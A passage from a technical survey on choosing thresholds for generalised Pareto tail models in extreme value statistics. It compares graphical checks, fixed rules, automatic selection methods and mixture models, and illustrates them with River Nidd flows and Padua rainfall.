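|---|---|---|---|
| 0.395 | 0.21 | 0.59 | Not yet stable |
| 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.42 | Fairly stable |
| 1.2 | 0.003 | 0.38 | Unstable |

An analyst using the Hill plot would choose a threshold of 0.85 inches and estimate a shape about three times the GPD's estimate at the same threshold. The plot can help to choose k for Hill's estimator, but it cannot show whether the estimator suits the data. The three kinds of plot also disagree for summer rainfall at Padua, where the mean residual life plot seems to settle near 50 millimetres, the Hill plot is stable for the largest 150 or so values, and the parameter stability plot is consistent with the lowest candidate threshold, 13.6 millimetres.

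### Quantile-quantile plots

Stability plots compare fits with each other, so a flat stretch does not guarantee that any of the fits matches the data. A *quantile-quantile plot* (Q-Q plot) checks this for one threshold at a time. It plots the i-th smallest of the k excesses against the fitted GPD quantile at level i/(k + 1):

$$\frac{\hat\sigma_u}{\hat\xi}\left[\left(1-\frac{i}{k+1}\right)^{-\hat\xi}-1\right].$$

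The points lie close to the diagonal if the model fits. If they curve away from it at the top, the fitted tail is too light or too heavy.

The highest points on the plot scatter widely even when the model is right. For the river's 200 exceedances, the plot would pair the largest flow with a fitted value of about 120. The largest of 200 such flows has a 95% chance of falling between 99 and 195, so a point far from the diagonal may not indicate a poor fit. Analysts therefore add tolerance bands by simulating many samples from the fitted GPD, refitting the model to each one, and marking the range that contains most of the simulated points.

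Because its bands are wide, the Q-Q plot can reject thresholds that are much too low but is poor at choosing between reasonable ones. At Padua, every observation lay within the bands at the lowest threshold that Belzile and Davison considered. A good Q-Q plot also gives little assurance about extrapolation far beyond the data. The two fits to Venezuelan rainfall described earlier both looked acceptable on the usual plots but gave very different return periods.

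### Fixed rules

Fixed rules avoid these difficulties by setting the number of exceedances in advance. Scarrott and MacDonald trace several of them:

- **The largest 10%:** DuMouchel proposed this in 1983, and it is still in frequent use.
- **The square root of n:** Ferreira and colleagues used it in simulations, but Scarrott and MacDonald could not find a formal derivation.
- **n^(2/3) / log(log n):** Loretan and Phillips proposed this rule from experience with data, and Ho and Wan (2002) and Omran and McKenzie (1999) adopted it.

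People who analyse many share-return series often use one quantile level for all of them, because inspecting every plot would take too long. When the threshold varies with season or location, modellers usually set it at the 80% or 90% quantile. Hydrologists often choose the threshold that gives a fixed average number of flood peaks a year, commonly one or three. Sometimes the threshold comes from an outside requirement, such as a government pollution target.

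In *Extended Generalised Pareto Models for Tail Estimation*, Papastathopoulos and Tawn (2011) simulated 10,000 samples of normal data at each of three sample sizes n. They found the GPD thresholds with the lowest RMSE for two levels beyond the sample, which are exceeded on average once in 1.5n and once in 5n observations. The table gives these thresholds as shares of the data kept and compares them with the fixed rules.

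| Sample size n | Best share, nearer level | Best share, farther level | Square-root rule | Loretan and Phillips's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 59% | 10% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 33% | 25% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| 10,000 | 4.5% | 7.5% | 1.0% | 2.1% |

The 10% rule keeps far too few observations from the smaller samples and somewhat too many from the largest. The two rules that adapt to the sample size keep too few at every size. These results are only for normal data, but the square-root rule also does badly for the heavy-tailed Burr distribution used earlier, where it doubles the RMSE of Hill's shape estimate at 10,000 observations.

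The 10% rule is better supported at moderate sample sizes. In Belzile and Davison's simulations with 2,000 observations, it comes close to the best thresholds, so an analyst with a few thousand observations can reasonably start from 10%. Nothing supports using the same percentage with 100 or a million observations, for the theoretical reason given earlier.

Keeping three peaks a year also keeps a fixed share of the data, so it has the same weakness. The square-root rule depends on what counts as an observation. For 35 years of river flow, it keeps 113 values if n is the number of days, but only 12 if n is the number of recorded storm peaks (154).

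### The River Nidd

The River Nidd in Yorkshire is the standard example of a record whose threshold is hard to choose. R Documentation's *The River Nidd Data* describes a public copy with 154 storm peaks above 65 cubic metres per second, recorded at Hunsingore Weir from 1934 to 1969, or about 4.4 a year. Half the peaks are within 17 cubic metres per second of that cutoff, but a tenth exceed it by more than 84. If the excesses were exponential with the same median, the top tenth would start about 55 above the cutoff.

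The fitted shape ξ changes greatly with the threshold. Murphy and colleagues found estimates near 0.5 at low thresholds and near −0.5 at high ones, so the same river appears to have either a very heavy tail or an upper limit, depending on the threshold. Their automatic method chose 67.1, where ξ is 0.26 with a 95% interval from 0.06 to 0.46. Another automatic method chose 149.1, which leaves about 15 flows and gives ξ = −0.15, with an interval from −1.00 to 0.70.

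Papastathopoulos and Tawn extended the GPD with a third parameter κ, which equals 1 when the GPD is correct, and plotted its estimate against the threshold. The lowest threshold at which the estimate was very close to 1 was 75.3, where the GPD shape is 0.48. Wadsworth and Tawn had chosen 75 by a different method.

For higher thresholds, *Quasi-conjugate Bayes estimates for GPD parameters and application to heavy tails modelling* (Diebolt, Garrido and colleagues, 2011) gives return levels from ML and from a Bayesian method that assumes a positive ξ. Two other analyses use a Weibull-type tail, for which the limiting ξ is zero. *Bias-reduced extreme quantiles estimators of Weibull-tail distributions* (2011) gives a 100-year level of 359, and *Bias-reduced estimators of the Weibull tail-coefficient* (2011) gives 366 from the 29 largest flows.

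The table shows how these choices affect the 100-year level, here the flow that the river exceeds once in 100 years on average. The levels for the two lowest thresholds are calculated from the published parameters, assuming 149 and about 105 flows above them, respectively. The ML shape parameters at thresholds 100 and 120 are calculated from the published 50-year and 100-year levels.

| Threshold | Flows above it | Method | Shape ξ | 100-year level |
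|---|---|---|---|---|
| 67.1 | 149 | ML | 0.26 | about 415 |
| 75.3 | about 105 | ML | 0.48 | about 650 |
| 100 | 39 | ML | about 0 | 340 |
| 120 | 24 | ML | about −0.07 | 307 |
| 100 | 39 | Bayesian, ξ > 0 | positive | 457 |
| 120 | 24 | Bayesian, ξ > 0 | positive | 499 |

With maximum likelihood (ML) alone, the choice of threshold changes the estimated 100-year level by a factor of two. Raising the threshold from 100 to 120 lowers the ML estimate but raises the Bayesian one, because the Bayesian method rules out the negative shape parameters that the data above 120 slightly favour.

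Fixed rules do no better here. A rule of three peaks a year gives a threshold near 75 and a 100-year level near 650, while a rule of one peak a year gives a threshold a little above 100 and a 100-year level near 340.

The estimate of 650 is the least credible because its shape of 0.48 is close to the point at which the variance becomes infinite and more than three standard deviations above the mean of Martins and Stedinger's prior for flood data. But the record does not exclude it. Diebolt and colleagues report that Davison and Smith's 1990 Bayesian analysis gave 95% intervals of 220 to 935 with the threshold at 100 and 225 to 940 with the threshold at 120. Both intervals contain every estimate in the table, so a single figure for the 100-year flood is much less informative than it looks.

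The record also cannot show whether a threshold below 65 would work, because it contains no smaller flows. Murphy and colleagues suggest that the cutoff may have been too high, in which case including more of the smaller storm peaks would have helped to estimate the tail.

### Disagreement between analysts

Scarrott and MacDonald object that graphical methods require considerable expertise and are rather subjective. Another analyst may choose a different threshold from the same plots. In the pyextremes guide's water-level example, the mean residual life plot is roughly straight for thresholds between 1.2 and 1.8, the parameters stabilize from about 1.2, and the 100-year level is stable above 1.4. The guide picks 1.5, but 1.4 or 1.6 would be just as defensible.

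Scarrott and MacDonald note that graphs make analysts look at the data and judge the fit, which can expose faults that a single score misses. Belzile and Davison ran an automatic version of the mean residual life plot on the Padua rainfall, and it returned the lowest candidate threshold. Its fitted line lay below all the points above 40 millimetres, which anyone looking at the plot would have noticed. At Fort Collins, the plot shows the averages leaving the fitted line above 1.2 inches, which a program that reports only the selected threshold would hide.

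An algorithm makes a result reproducible only for people who use the same algorithm and settings. On the Nidd record, the automatic methods that Belzile and Davison compared kept between 6 and 153 of the 154 flows. Analysts who use graphs can reduce the problem by writing down their criterion before seeing any return levels and by publishing the estimates at rejected thresholds. The pyextremes guide also recommends checking the result against a block maxima fit and treating a widely varying answer as a finding in itself.

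## Choosing a threshold automatically

Choosing thresholds from plots is impractical when an analyst has hundreds of records. Bader, Yan and Zhang (2016), in *Automated Threshold Selection for Extreme Value Analysis via Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, needed a threshold for each of 720 rainfall stations in California, Oregon and Washington. Collings, Murphy-Barltrop and colleagues (2025), in *Automated tail-informed threshold selection for extreme coastal sea levels*, needed one for each of 417 tide gauges around the world. A computer can choose each threshold if the analyst supplies a list of candidates, usually sample quantiles, and a rule for picking one.

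Belzile and Davison review more than 40 rules for choosing a threshold automatically. Some test whether the GPD fits, and others look for the point where the shape estimates stop changing. The rest score each candidate threshold on its fit, its predictions or the likely error of its estimate, and pick the best.

### Tests of fit

The most direct rule is to test the GPD at every candidate and take the lowest one that passes. Bader and colleagues compared four tests and found that the Anderson–Darling test detected a wrong model most often in the great majority of cases. It works as follows:

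1. Fit the GPD to the k excesses over the candidate threshold by maximum likelihood.
2. Convert each excess x into its fitted probability z = H(x). If the GPD holds, these probabilities spread almost evenly between 0 and 1.
3. Sort them and calculate

$$A^2=-k-\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}(2i-1)\left[\log z_{(i)}+\log\left(1-z_{(k+1-i)}\right)\right],$$

which grows as the probabilities become less even, especially near 0 and 1.

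4. Find the p-value, the probability of a value of A² at least this large when the GPD is correct.

A threshold can pass a goodness-of-fit test merely because few excesses remain above it. When Bader and colleagues drew samples from a lognormal distribution, the test rejected the GPD in 13% of samples of 50 observations and 98% of samples of 400. Raising the threshold shrinks the sample, so the p-value tends to rise even if the fit is no better.

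Testing many candidate thresholds also raises the chance of a false rejection. Bader and colleagues simulated data that followed a GPD exactly and tested ten thresholds on each sample. The chance of at least one false rejection was two to three times the nominal rate. An analyst who starts at the lowest candidate and stops at the first one that passes may instead accept a bad threshold that passed by chance.

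They therefore used *ForwardStop*, a rule for testing hypotheses in a fixed order. Let $p_1,\dots,p_l$ be the p-values from the lowest candidate to the highest. The rule rejects the first $\hat k$ candidates, where

$$\hat k=\max\left\{k:\ -\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log(1-p_i)\le\alpha\right\},$$

and the analyst uses the next one. Suppose that α = 0.05 and six candidates have p-values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.08, 0.02, 0.30 and 0.55. The running averages are 0.001, 0.006, 0.031, 0.029, 0.094 and 0.212, so ForwardStop rejects the first four candidates and picks the fifth. Stopping at the first p-value above 0.05 would pick the third.

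Bader and colleagues tested the rules on 1,000 simulated data sets in which only the upper half of the values followed a GPD. Reaching the right threshold required about 33 rejections. The median number was 33 with ForwardStop, 29 when stopping at the first threshold that passed, and 22 with *StrongStop*, a stricter rule that limits the chance of even one false rejection. ForwardStop also gave the least biased return level estimates.

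At the 720 real stations, with up to 37 candidate thresholds each, ForwardStop rejected every threshold at 348 stations, compared with 63 for stopping at the first pass and 3 for StrongStop. Bader and colleagues see these rejections as a useful warning not to fit the GPD at those stations, but ForwardStop leaves nearly half of the stations without an estimate.

Rounding may explain some of the rejections. The test compares the data with unrounded simulated values, so tied observations can look like a bad fit, and Belzile and Davison found the method extremely sensitive to this. The rejected stations also had smaller rainfall amounts, averaging 0.62 centimetres against 1.29 elsewhere, so the same rounding affected them more in relative terms.

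The proof that ForwardStop controls its error rate assumes independent p-values, so it doesn't apply here, because tests at neighbouring thresholds share most of their data. In Bader and colleagues' simulations, the error rate still stayed close to the nominal one.

Northrop and Coleman's 2014 method tests threshold stability directly. It allows ξ to differ between each pair of neighbouring candidates, with the scales tied together so that the density has no jumps. It then tests whether all the shapes above a given candidate are equal. The test needs only the ordinary GPD fit, because it measures how steeply the likelihood would rise if the shapes were free to differ. Analysts usually choose the lowest candidate with a p-value above 5%, or the lowest one above which every p-value exceeds 5%.

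This test is much weaker against some alternatives. For the samples of 400 lognormal values, it rejected the GPD in only 8% of cases.

Choosing a threshold from the test's p-values also requires judgement. Northrop, Attalides and Jonathan (2015), in *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty*, applied the test to the wave heights of 628 storms in the northern North Sea. A 5% rule pointed to a very low threshold, but the p-values rose sharply only near the 70% quantile. For 315 storms in the Gulf of Mexico, the 5% rule pointed to a threshold near the 10% quantile, and the sharp rise came near the 55% quantile.

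### Changes between successive estimates

Wadsworth's 2016 method removes the dependence that makes parameter stability plots hard to read by working with the changes between successive estimates. Let $\hat\xi_j$ be the ML shape estimate at candidate j, and let $V_j$ be its variance. If the GPD holds above both thresholds, the covariance of $\hat\xi_j$ and $\hat\xi_{j+1}$ is $V_j$ in large samples. The variance of their difference is therefore $V_{j+1}+V_j-2V_j$, and the standardised changes

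$$\hat\xi^*_j=\frac{\hat\xi_{j+1}-\hat\xi_j}{\sqrt{V_{j+1}-V_j}}$$

behave like independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

For the river in the earlier examples, the shape estimates from 200 and 32 exceedances have variances of 0.006 and 0.038. Their difference has a standard deviation of 0.18, so a change in the estimate from 0.10 to 0.30 would be only 1.1 standard deviations.

The rest of the procedure looks for the point where the changes start to behave this way:

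1. Calculate the standardised changes for all candidates.
2. For each candidate, fit a model in which the changes below it are normal with an unknown mean and variance, while those above it are standard normal.
3. Compare the best of these models with one in which every change is standard normal, using a likelihood-ratio test.
4. If the test favours a break, use the candidate at the break. Otherwise, use the lowest candidate.

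In practice the method often fails to return a threshold. When candidates lie close together, $V_{j+1}$ and $V_j$ are nearly equal, and the estimated difference can be negative. Murphy and colleagues got no threshold in 26% of simulated samples of 480 values, and the software failed systematically when ξ was below −0.05. In Belzile and Davison's runs, the method failed a third of the time but was generally competitive when it worked.

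### Scores of fit

Murphy and colleagues take the quantile-quantile plot as their starting point and turn it into a number, the *expected quantile discrepancy* (EQD). It measures the average gap between the data and the fitted GPD. For each candidate u with k excesses:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of k values, with replacement, from the excesses.
2. Fit the GPD to this sample by maximum likelihood, which gives $\hat\sigma_b$ and $\hat\xi_b$.
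3. Calculate the average distance between the fitted quantiles and those of the same bootstrap sample,

$$d_b(u)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left|\frac{\hat\sigma_b}{\hat\xi_b}\left[(1-p_j)^{-\hat\xi_b}-1\right]-Q_b(p_j)\right|,\qquad p_j=\frac{j}{m+1},$$

where $Q_b$ interpolates linearly between the sorted values of the bootstrap sample.

4. Repeat B times and average the results to get the score of u.

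The analyst uses the candidate with the lowest score. Murphy and colleagues recommend B = 100 and m = 500.

The score penalises high thresholds even if the GPD is exactly right. In that case it is roughly proportional to σ_u/√k, because sample quantiles scatter more when there are fewer exceedances. For the river, σ_u/√k is 10/√200 = 0.71 at a threshold of 50 and 12/√32 = 2.12 at 70. The score is therefore about three times lower at 50 unless the GPD fits noticeably worse there, so it reflects both bias and variance.

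The bootstrap makes the choice of threshold more stable. Without it, the RMSE of the selected threshold roughly doubled in three of the four main simulation designs and fell slightly in the fourth.

Murphy and colleagues compared the EQD with Wadsworth's method and with a predictive method by Northrop and colleagues, which the next part describes. They drew 500 samples from each of these designs:

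- **Jump:** one sixth of the values lie evenly between 0.5 and 1, and the rest follow a GPD above 1. The density jumps at the true threshold of 1. The samples contain 480, 1,200 or 2,400 values, with ξ = 0.1 for the two smaller sizes and −0.05 for the largest.
- **Gradual:** 1,000 values from a GPD starting at zero, with a random thinning that removes many of the values below 1. The 279 values above 1 follow a GPD with ξ = 0.1, and the density has no jump.
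- **Normal:** 2,000 or 20,000 values from a standard normal distribution, for which no threshold is exactly right.

The candidate thresholds were 20 sample quantiles from 0% to 95% for the jump and gradual designs, and quantiles from 50% to 95% for normal data. The table gives the RMSE of the selected threshold and of the estimated quantile that one value in 100n exceeds, where n is the sample size. The figures for Wadsworth's method exclude the samples in which it failed.

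| Design | Threshold: EQD | Threshold: Wadsworth | Threshold: Northrop | Quantile: EQD | Quantile: Wadsworth | Quantile: Northrop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jump, 480 values | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 22.9 |
| Jump, 1,200 values | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 7.1 |
| Jump, 2,400 values | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Gradual, 1,000 values | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
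| Normal, 2,000 values | – | – | – | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| Normal, 20,000 values | – | – | – | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

The EQD locates a jump in the density almost exactly, but real data seldom have one. In the gradual design, it selects a threshold about 0.5 too low on average. Its quantile estimates are still the best of the three, because the reduction in variance from the extra data more than offsets the bias. With 20,000 normal values, variance matters less, and the higher thresholds from the predictive method do better.

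Even the best method leaves a large error. For the jump design with 1,200 values, the RMSE of the EQD's quantile estimate is a fifth of the true value, 11.8.

Even the EQD's choice can depend on the list of candidate thresholds when a record is difficult, although Murphy and colleagues stress that it hardly does. Across seven lists for the River Nidd, they found that the EQD selected thresholds between 65 and 67 cubic metres per second, while the predictive method's choices ranged from 65 to 109. But when Belzile and Davison used another list, the EQD kept only 30 of the 154 flows, whereas a threshold of 67 keeps 149.

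The EQD averages over evenly spaced probabilities with equal weight, so 90% of the terms come from the lower 90% of the excesses. Collings and colleagues modified the EQD in a method called *TAILS*, which ignores probabilities below a cutoff and gives more weight to the largest values. They applied it to daily maximum sea levels from the 417 tide gauges, whose records average 66 years.

TAILS selected higher thresholds than the existing automatic method. On average, its fits did better than those from that method or from a fixed 98% quantile on a version of the Anderson–Darling test that concentrates on the upper tail. Its estimates are more uncertain, as Collings and colleagues acknowledge. The test comparison favours a method designed to fit the largest observations, and a close fit to them does not guarantee good forecasts of larger ones. However, simulations by Belzile and Davison support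 TAILS over the EQD for heavy-tailed data.

L-moments provide a score that needs no resampling. For a GPD, the L-skewness τ₃ determines the L-kurtosis τ₄, a similar ratio that describes how much of the spread comes from the extremes:

$$\tau_4=\frac{\tau_3(1+5\tau_3)}{5+\tau_3}.$$

An exponential tail, for example, has τ₃ = 1/3 and τ₄ = 1/6. Silva Lomba and Fraga Alves calculate both ratios from the excesses over each candidate threshold and select the one whose point lies closest to this curve. In *L-moments for automatic threshold selection in extreme value analysis* (2019), they also analyse the North Sea wave heights, for which thresholds at the 77.5% and 73.1% quantiles gave 10,000-year levels only 0.4 metres apart. They attribute the small differences between return levels to the light tail of these data, so the choice of threshold may matter more for heavy-tailed records.

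### Predictive performance and averaging over thresholds

Likelihoods at different thresholds are not comparable, so Northrop and colleagues compare candidate thresholds by how well the model fitted at each one predicts values above one fixed *validation threshold* v. They use cross-validation, leaving out one observation at a time and predicting it from the others.

For a candidate u, the model has three parameters: the exceedance rate ζ, the scale σ_u and the shape ξ. Threshold stability turns them into an exceedance rate $\zeta_v$ and a scale $\sigma_v$ for v. The score for a single observation x is then

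$$f_v(x)=\begin{cases}1-\zeta_v & \text{if } x\le v,\\ \zeta_v\,h_v(x-v) & \text{if } x>v,\end{cases}$$

where $h_v$ is the density of the GPD with scale σ_v and shape ξ. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set v equal to the highest candidate.
2. For a candidate u, leave out observation r and find the Bayesian distribution of the parameters from the remaining data.
3. Average $f_v(x_r)$ over that distribution.
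4. Repeat for all n observations and add up the logarithms. The total, T(u), is the score of the candidate, and the highest score is best.

Northrop and colleagues average over the parameters because a single ML estimate can let one observation rule out a threshold. This happens when the estimated shape is negative and the left-out value lies above the fitted upper bound, so its density is zero. Averaging includes parameter values for which the observation is possible.

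The threshold v is set at the highest candidate because a higher v would only lose information. Some values that now count in full would contribute only the fact that they lie below v, while the predictions for the values above v would stay the same. Northrop and colleagues also cite a suggestion that at least 50 excesses should remain above the highest candidate, which limits that candidate to the 92% quantile for the North Sea data and the 84% quantile for the Gulf of Mexico data.

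The same scores allow the analyst to avoid choosing one threshold. If all candidates are equally plausible beforehand, *Bayesian model averaging* gives candidate i the weight

$$w_i=\frac{\exp\{T(u_i)\}}{\sum_j\exp\{T(u_j)\}}.$$

Suppose three candidates have scores of −410.0, −408.5 and −409.2, which give weights of 0.13, 0.58 and 0.29. If their estimates of the yearly probability of some flood level are 0.2%, 0.4% and 1.0%, the weighted average is 0.55%. Using only the best candidate would give 0.4% and ignore the other two, although the data hardly distinguish among the three.

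Averaging also accounts for uncertainty about the threshold in the forecast itself, whereas Murphy and colleagues account for it in the confidence interval, which they widen by repeating the selection on resampled data.

Belzile and Davison agree with Murphy and colleagues that the threshold with the highest score varies greatly from sample to sample. They also point out that the model is not a proper joint distribution for all the data above the lowest candidate threshold, which seems to affect the comparison. Averaging across thresholds still performed competitively in all their scenarios, with nearly equal weights on most candidates. The poor quantile estimates in Murphy and colleagues' table come from single thresholds, so they are not evidence against averaging.

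### Estimated error of Hill's estimator

For heavy tails, many procedures estimate the mean squared error of Hill's estimator at each number of exceedances k and pick the k with the smallest estimated error. The formula given earlier gives the best k in theory, but it requires the second-order quantities β and ρ. Using estimates of β and ρ often works, but Belzile and Davison found that it can fail catastrophically on individual data sets.

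Peter Hall's 1990 method estimates the error by resampling:

1. Calculate Hill's estimate from the $k_0$ largest of the n observations, and treat it as a provisional true value.
2. Draw many samples of a smaller size m, with replacement, and calculate Hill's estimate for every k in each sample.
3. For each k, average the squared differences from the provisional value. Let k(m) be the k with the smallest average.
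4. Scale the result up to the full sample:

$$\hat k=k(m)\left(\frac{n}{m}\right)^{-2\rho/(1-2\rho)}.$$

Hall set ρ = −1, which makes the exponent 2/3. Belzile and Davison used $k_0=2\sqrt n$ and $m=n^{0.955}$, so for 2,000 observations $k_0$ is 89 and m is 1,420. If the best k in the smaller samples is 100, the estimate for the full sample is 126. With ρ = −0.5 it would be 119, so a wrong ρ has little effect on this step when m is close to n. If m were 500 and the best k were still 100, the estimate would be 252 with ρ = −1 and 200 with ρ = −0.5. The method is also sensitive to $k_0$, because a biased provisional value distorts every estimated error.

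Daníelsson, Peng and colleagues (2001), in *Using a bootstrap method to choose the sample fraction*, remove the need for both ρ and the provisional value. They resample at two sizes, $m_1$ and a smaller $m_2=m_1^2/n$. The best k grows in proportion to $n^a$, where a depends on ρ, so

$$\frac{k(m_1)^2}{k(m_2)}\approx\frac{c\,m_1^{2a}}{m_2^{a}}=c\,n^{a}=k(n),$$

and the unknown a and c drop out. In the earlier Burr example with 10,000 observations, the best k was 585. Samples of 2,000 and 400 would have best values of about 200 and 68, and 200²/68 is 588.

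They also resample the difference between two estimators of ξ. This difference is known to converge to zero, so zero replaces the provisional value. A correction factor then converts the best k for the difference into the best k for Hill's estimator.

According to Daníelsson and colleagues, the only arbitrary choice left is the number of resamples. But the ratio magnifies errors, so a k(m₁) that is 10% too high makes the result 21% too high. Belzile and Davison note that the result can be zero or larger than n, and that the calculation takes over two minutes with 1,000 exceedances.

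In Murphy and colleagues' jump design with 1,200 values, the double bootstrap had a threshold RMSE of 2.8, compared with 0.05 for the EQD. This comparison is unfair to the bootstrap, which chooses a threshold for Hill's estimator. The GPD holds above 1 in that design, but Hill's estimator also needs σ_u to equal ξu, and at the threshold of 1 these are 0.5 and 0.1. Hill's estimator therefore needs a much higher threshold for such data. The result shows that the estimator does not suit the data, and is little evidence of how well the bootstrap works.

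Schneider and colleagues choose k without resampling, using a method called *SAMSEE* (smooth estimator of the asymptotic mean squared error). It fixes ρ at −1 and estimates the bias from the difference between averages of Hill's estimates over ranges of k. These averages are smooth, so adding an estimate of the variance gives a smooth error curve, and the analyst uses the k at its minimum. Belzile and Davison found that SAMSEE works well for heavy tails but keeps very few observations when the tail is not heavy.

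### How the procedures compare

Belzile and Davison's main simulation estimated the 0.999 quantile for 16 distributions, using samples of 2,000 values and candidate thresholds from the 80% to the 98% quantile. They compared each method with an *oracle*, the best candidate in hindsight, which usually lies between the 87% and 90% quantiles.

For exponential data, the median error of the automatic methods was 1.6 to 2.0 times that of the oracle, which no method can match. The ratio was 2.2 to 3.2 for lognormal data and 3.5 to 5.4 for the heaviest and most slowly converging tail. The methods mostly differed less from each other than from the oracle, and none was best for every distribution.

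Many procedures returned the 80% quantile, the lowest candidate, more often than any other. With 2,000 values this is often a sensible choice, because the fitted shape hardly changes with the threshold for most of these distributions. But it means that whoever sets the lowest candidate is in effect choosing the threshold, and adding lower candidates could change the result for the same data.

Among the methods that use the GPD, Belzile and Davison single out TAILS and both versions of Northrop and colleagues' method as reasonably good overall. The EQD also did well relative to the oracle. For methods based on Hill's estimator, the best choice depended on the tail:

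- **Lowest bias for quantiles:** a 2001 test by Guillou and Hall of whether the logarithms of the ratios between successive large values behave like exponential variables.
- **Lowest mean squared error for ξ below 0.25:** a 2019 rule that minimises the largest gap between Weissman's quantiles and the data.
- **Lowest mean squared error for ξ of 0.5 or more:** a 2020 method by Bladt, Albrecher and Beirlant that works with trimmed versions of Hill's estimator.

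Since the best method depends on the shape, an analyst needs to know roughly how heavy the tail is before choosing one. Many of these methods also select far too many observations unless the software limits them. Belzile and Davison found that keeping that number, k, between 20 and 1,000 generally made the quantile estimates less variable.

Their application to Padua uses 3,311 daily totals above 2 millimetres from the summers of 1878 to 2016. The table shows the results for the methods described above.

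| Method | Values kept | Shape ξ | 100-year level (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northrop and Coleman | 34 | 0.09 | 117 |
| Wadsworth | 663 | 0.08 | 110 |
| EQD | 663 | 0.08 | 110 |
| TAILS | 332 | 0.12 | 115 |
| L-moment curve | 83 | 0.21 | 122 |
| Threshold averaging | 368 (average) | 0.13 | 119 |
| Hall's bootstrap, with Hill | 131 | 0.32 | 147 |
| Double bootstrap, with Hill | 28 | 0.24 | 118 |
| SAMSEE, with Hill | 62 | 0.29 | 132 |

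All 14 methods based on the GPD gave a 100-year level between 108 and 125 millimetres, even though the number of values they kept ranged from 34 to 663. The choice of method therefore matters little for this record, provided the analyst fits a GPD. All 14 use the same 139 summers, so their agreement does not make the estimated level precise.

A threshold can depend heavily on how an analyst applies a rule. When Belzile and Davison plotted the p-values from Northrop and Coleman's test, they chose the lowest candidate threshold, which kept 663 values. The automatic version of the test in their comparison kept 34.

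The 21 methods based on Hill's estimator and its variants gave figures from 48 to 348 millimetres. The highest came from a rule that kept 548 values, far too many for Hill's estimator on these data. The rules that used Hill's estimator with fewer than 200 values gave 107 to 160 millimetres.

The two lowest figures, 48 and 70, come from methods that put a different shape estimate into Weissman's formula. Neither can be close to a 100-year level, because in 139 summers 41 daily totals exceeded 48.5 millimetres and 10 exceeded 76 millimetres. Software that chooses thresholds for hundreds of records can also check its estimates against such counts.

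### Models without a single threshold

Some statisticians change the model instead of searching for a boundary. The *extended GPD* adds a parameter κ that lets the smaller excesses depart from the GPD. In the simplest version,

$$\Pr(X\le x)=H(x)^{\kappa},$$

and κ = 1 gives the ordinary GPD. Far out in the tail, $1-H(x)^\kappa$ is approximately κ(1 − H(x)), so κ multiplies the exceedance probability but leaves the shape ξ unchanged. With σ_u = 10, ξ = 0.1 and κ = 2, the probability of an excess above 69.9 is 0.00998, almost exactly twice the GPD's 0.005. Near zero the effect is much stronger. The density starts at zero if κ is above 1 and at infinity if κ is below 1, which suits some data badly. A 2022 version by Gamet and Jalbert avoids this behaviour.

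The extended model can use a lower threshold and so more data, but the estimate of κ is strongly correlated with those of the scale and the shape, which makes all three much less certain. The uncertainty in the return level increases by less, because the errors partly cancel. At Padua, extended models fitted at different thresholds gave essentially the same 100-year level as the GPD, but the upper ends of their confidence intervals tended to be higher. In other cases an extended model can change the result, as it did for Hurricane Harvey's rainfall at Hobby Airport.

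*Mixture models* describe all the data, with one distribution B for the bulk below u and a GPD above it:

$$F(y)=\begin{cases}(1-\phi)\,B(y)/B(u) & \text{if } y\le u,\\ (1-\phi)+\phi\,H(y-u) & \text{if } y>u,\end{cases}$$

where φ is the probability of exceeding u. As noted earlier, the analyst can estimate u along with the other parameters of such a model. A Bayesian analysis also averages the return level over all plausible thresholds, usually with a prior that favours high quantiles of the data.

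At Padua, the choice of B affected the tail. A mixture with a Weibull bulk put the threshold at the 85.5% quantile with ξ = 0.08, while a gamma bulk put it at the 80% quantile with ξ = 0.16. Neither bulk model fitted the ordinary rainfall adequately, although both tails looked satisfactory. The likelihood for u also often has several peaks, so a small change in the data can change the estimated threshold a lot.

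Some mixture models force the density to be continuous at the threshold u. This makes the fitted curve look more natural, but a bulk model that fits badly can then distort the tail even more. Bulk models without a fixed formula reduce this risk but need more computation. Murphy and colleagues left mixtures out of their comparison because the results depend strongly on the model for the data below the threshold.

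A *dynamic mixture* removes the boundary by shifting weight gradually from the bulk to the GPD as values increase. The GPD is not guaranteed to dominate in the upper tail, and Belzile and Davison report that dynamic mixtures tend to perform poorly. At Padua, the GPD already had half of the weight at the smallest rainfall totals, so ordinary rain probably influenced the estimated tail.

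## Confidence intervals and the calibration of forecasts

A *confidence interval* describes how far the estimate of a rare quantile may lie from the true level. An engineer who builds a dike to the estimated level also wants to know how often the water will rise above it. The forecast is *calibrated* if this happens as often as the analyst stated. An estimate that is correct on average can still be badly calibrated.

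### Three ways to calculate an interval

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure whose intervals contain the true value in 95% of samples. The percentage that a procedure achieves in practice is its *coverage*. Analysts mostly use three procedures to compute confidence intervals for quantiles.

The *delta method* treats the quantile formula as a straight line near the parameter estimates. It combines the variances and covariance of those estimates into one standard error and extends the interval 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimated quantile, so the interval is always symmetric. The river in the earlier examples had 200 exceedances of u = 50, with σ_u = 10 and ξ = 0.1. Its estimated 0.9999 quantile of 119.9 has a standard error of 12, so the interval runs from 96 to 143.

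For each candidate value of the quantile, *profile likelihood* finds the pair of scale and shape that makes the data most probable among all pairs that give that quantile. The 95% interval contains every candidate whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the overall maximum. If the likelihood for the river has its average form for these parameters, the interval runs from about 104 to 159, which is 16 below the estimate and 39 above it.

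The *parametric bootstrap* simulates new samples from the fitted model:

1. Draw 200 excesses from the fitted GPD.
2. Fit the GPD again and calculate the quantile.
3. Repeat many times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the quantiles.

For the shape parameter, Murphy and colleagues found that profile likelihood and the bootstrap gave very similar intervals, while the delta method gave narrower ones. The difference was small in a simulated data set of 1,000 values and larger for the 154 flows of the River Nidd. They prefer the bootstrap because the other two methods rely on large-sample theory, and exceedances are scarce. But the bootstrap samples are simulated from the fitted model, so if the estimated shape is too low, their tails will be too light and the upper end of the interval will probably be too low as well.

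### Why intervals for high quantiles are lopsided

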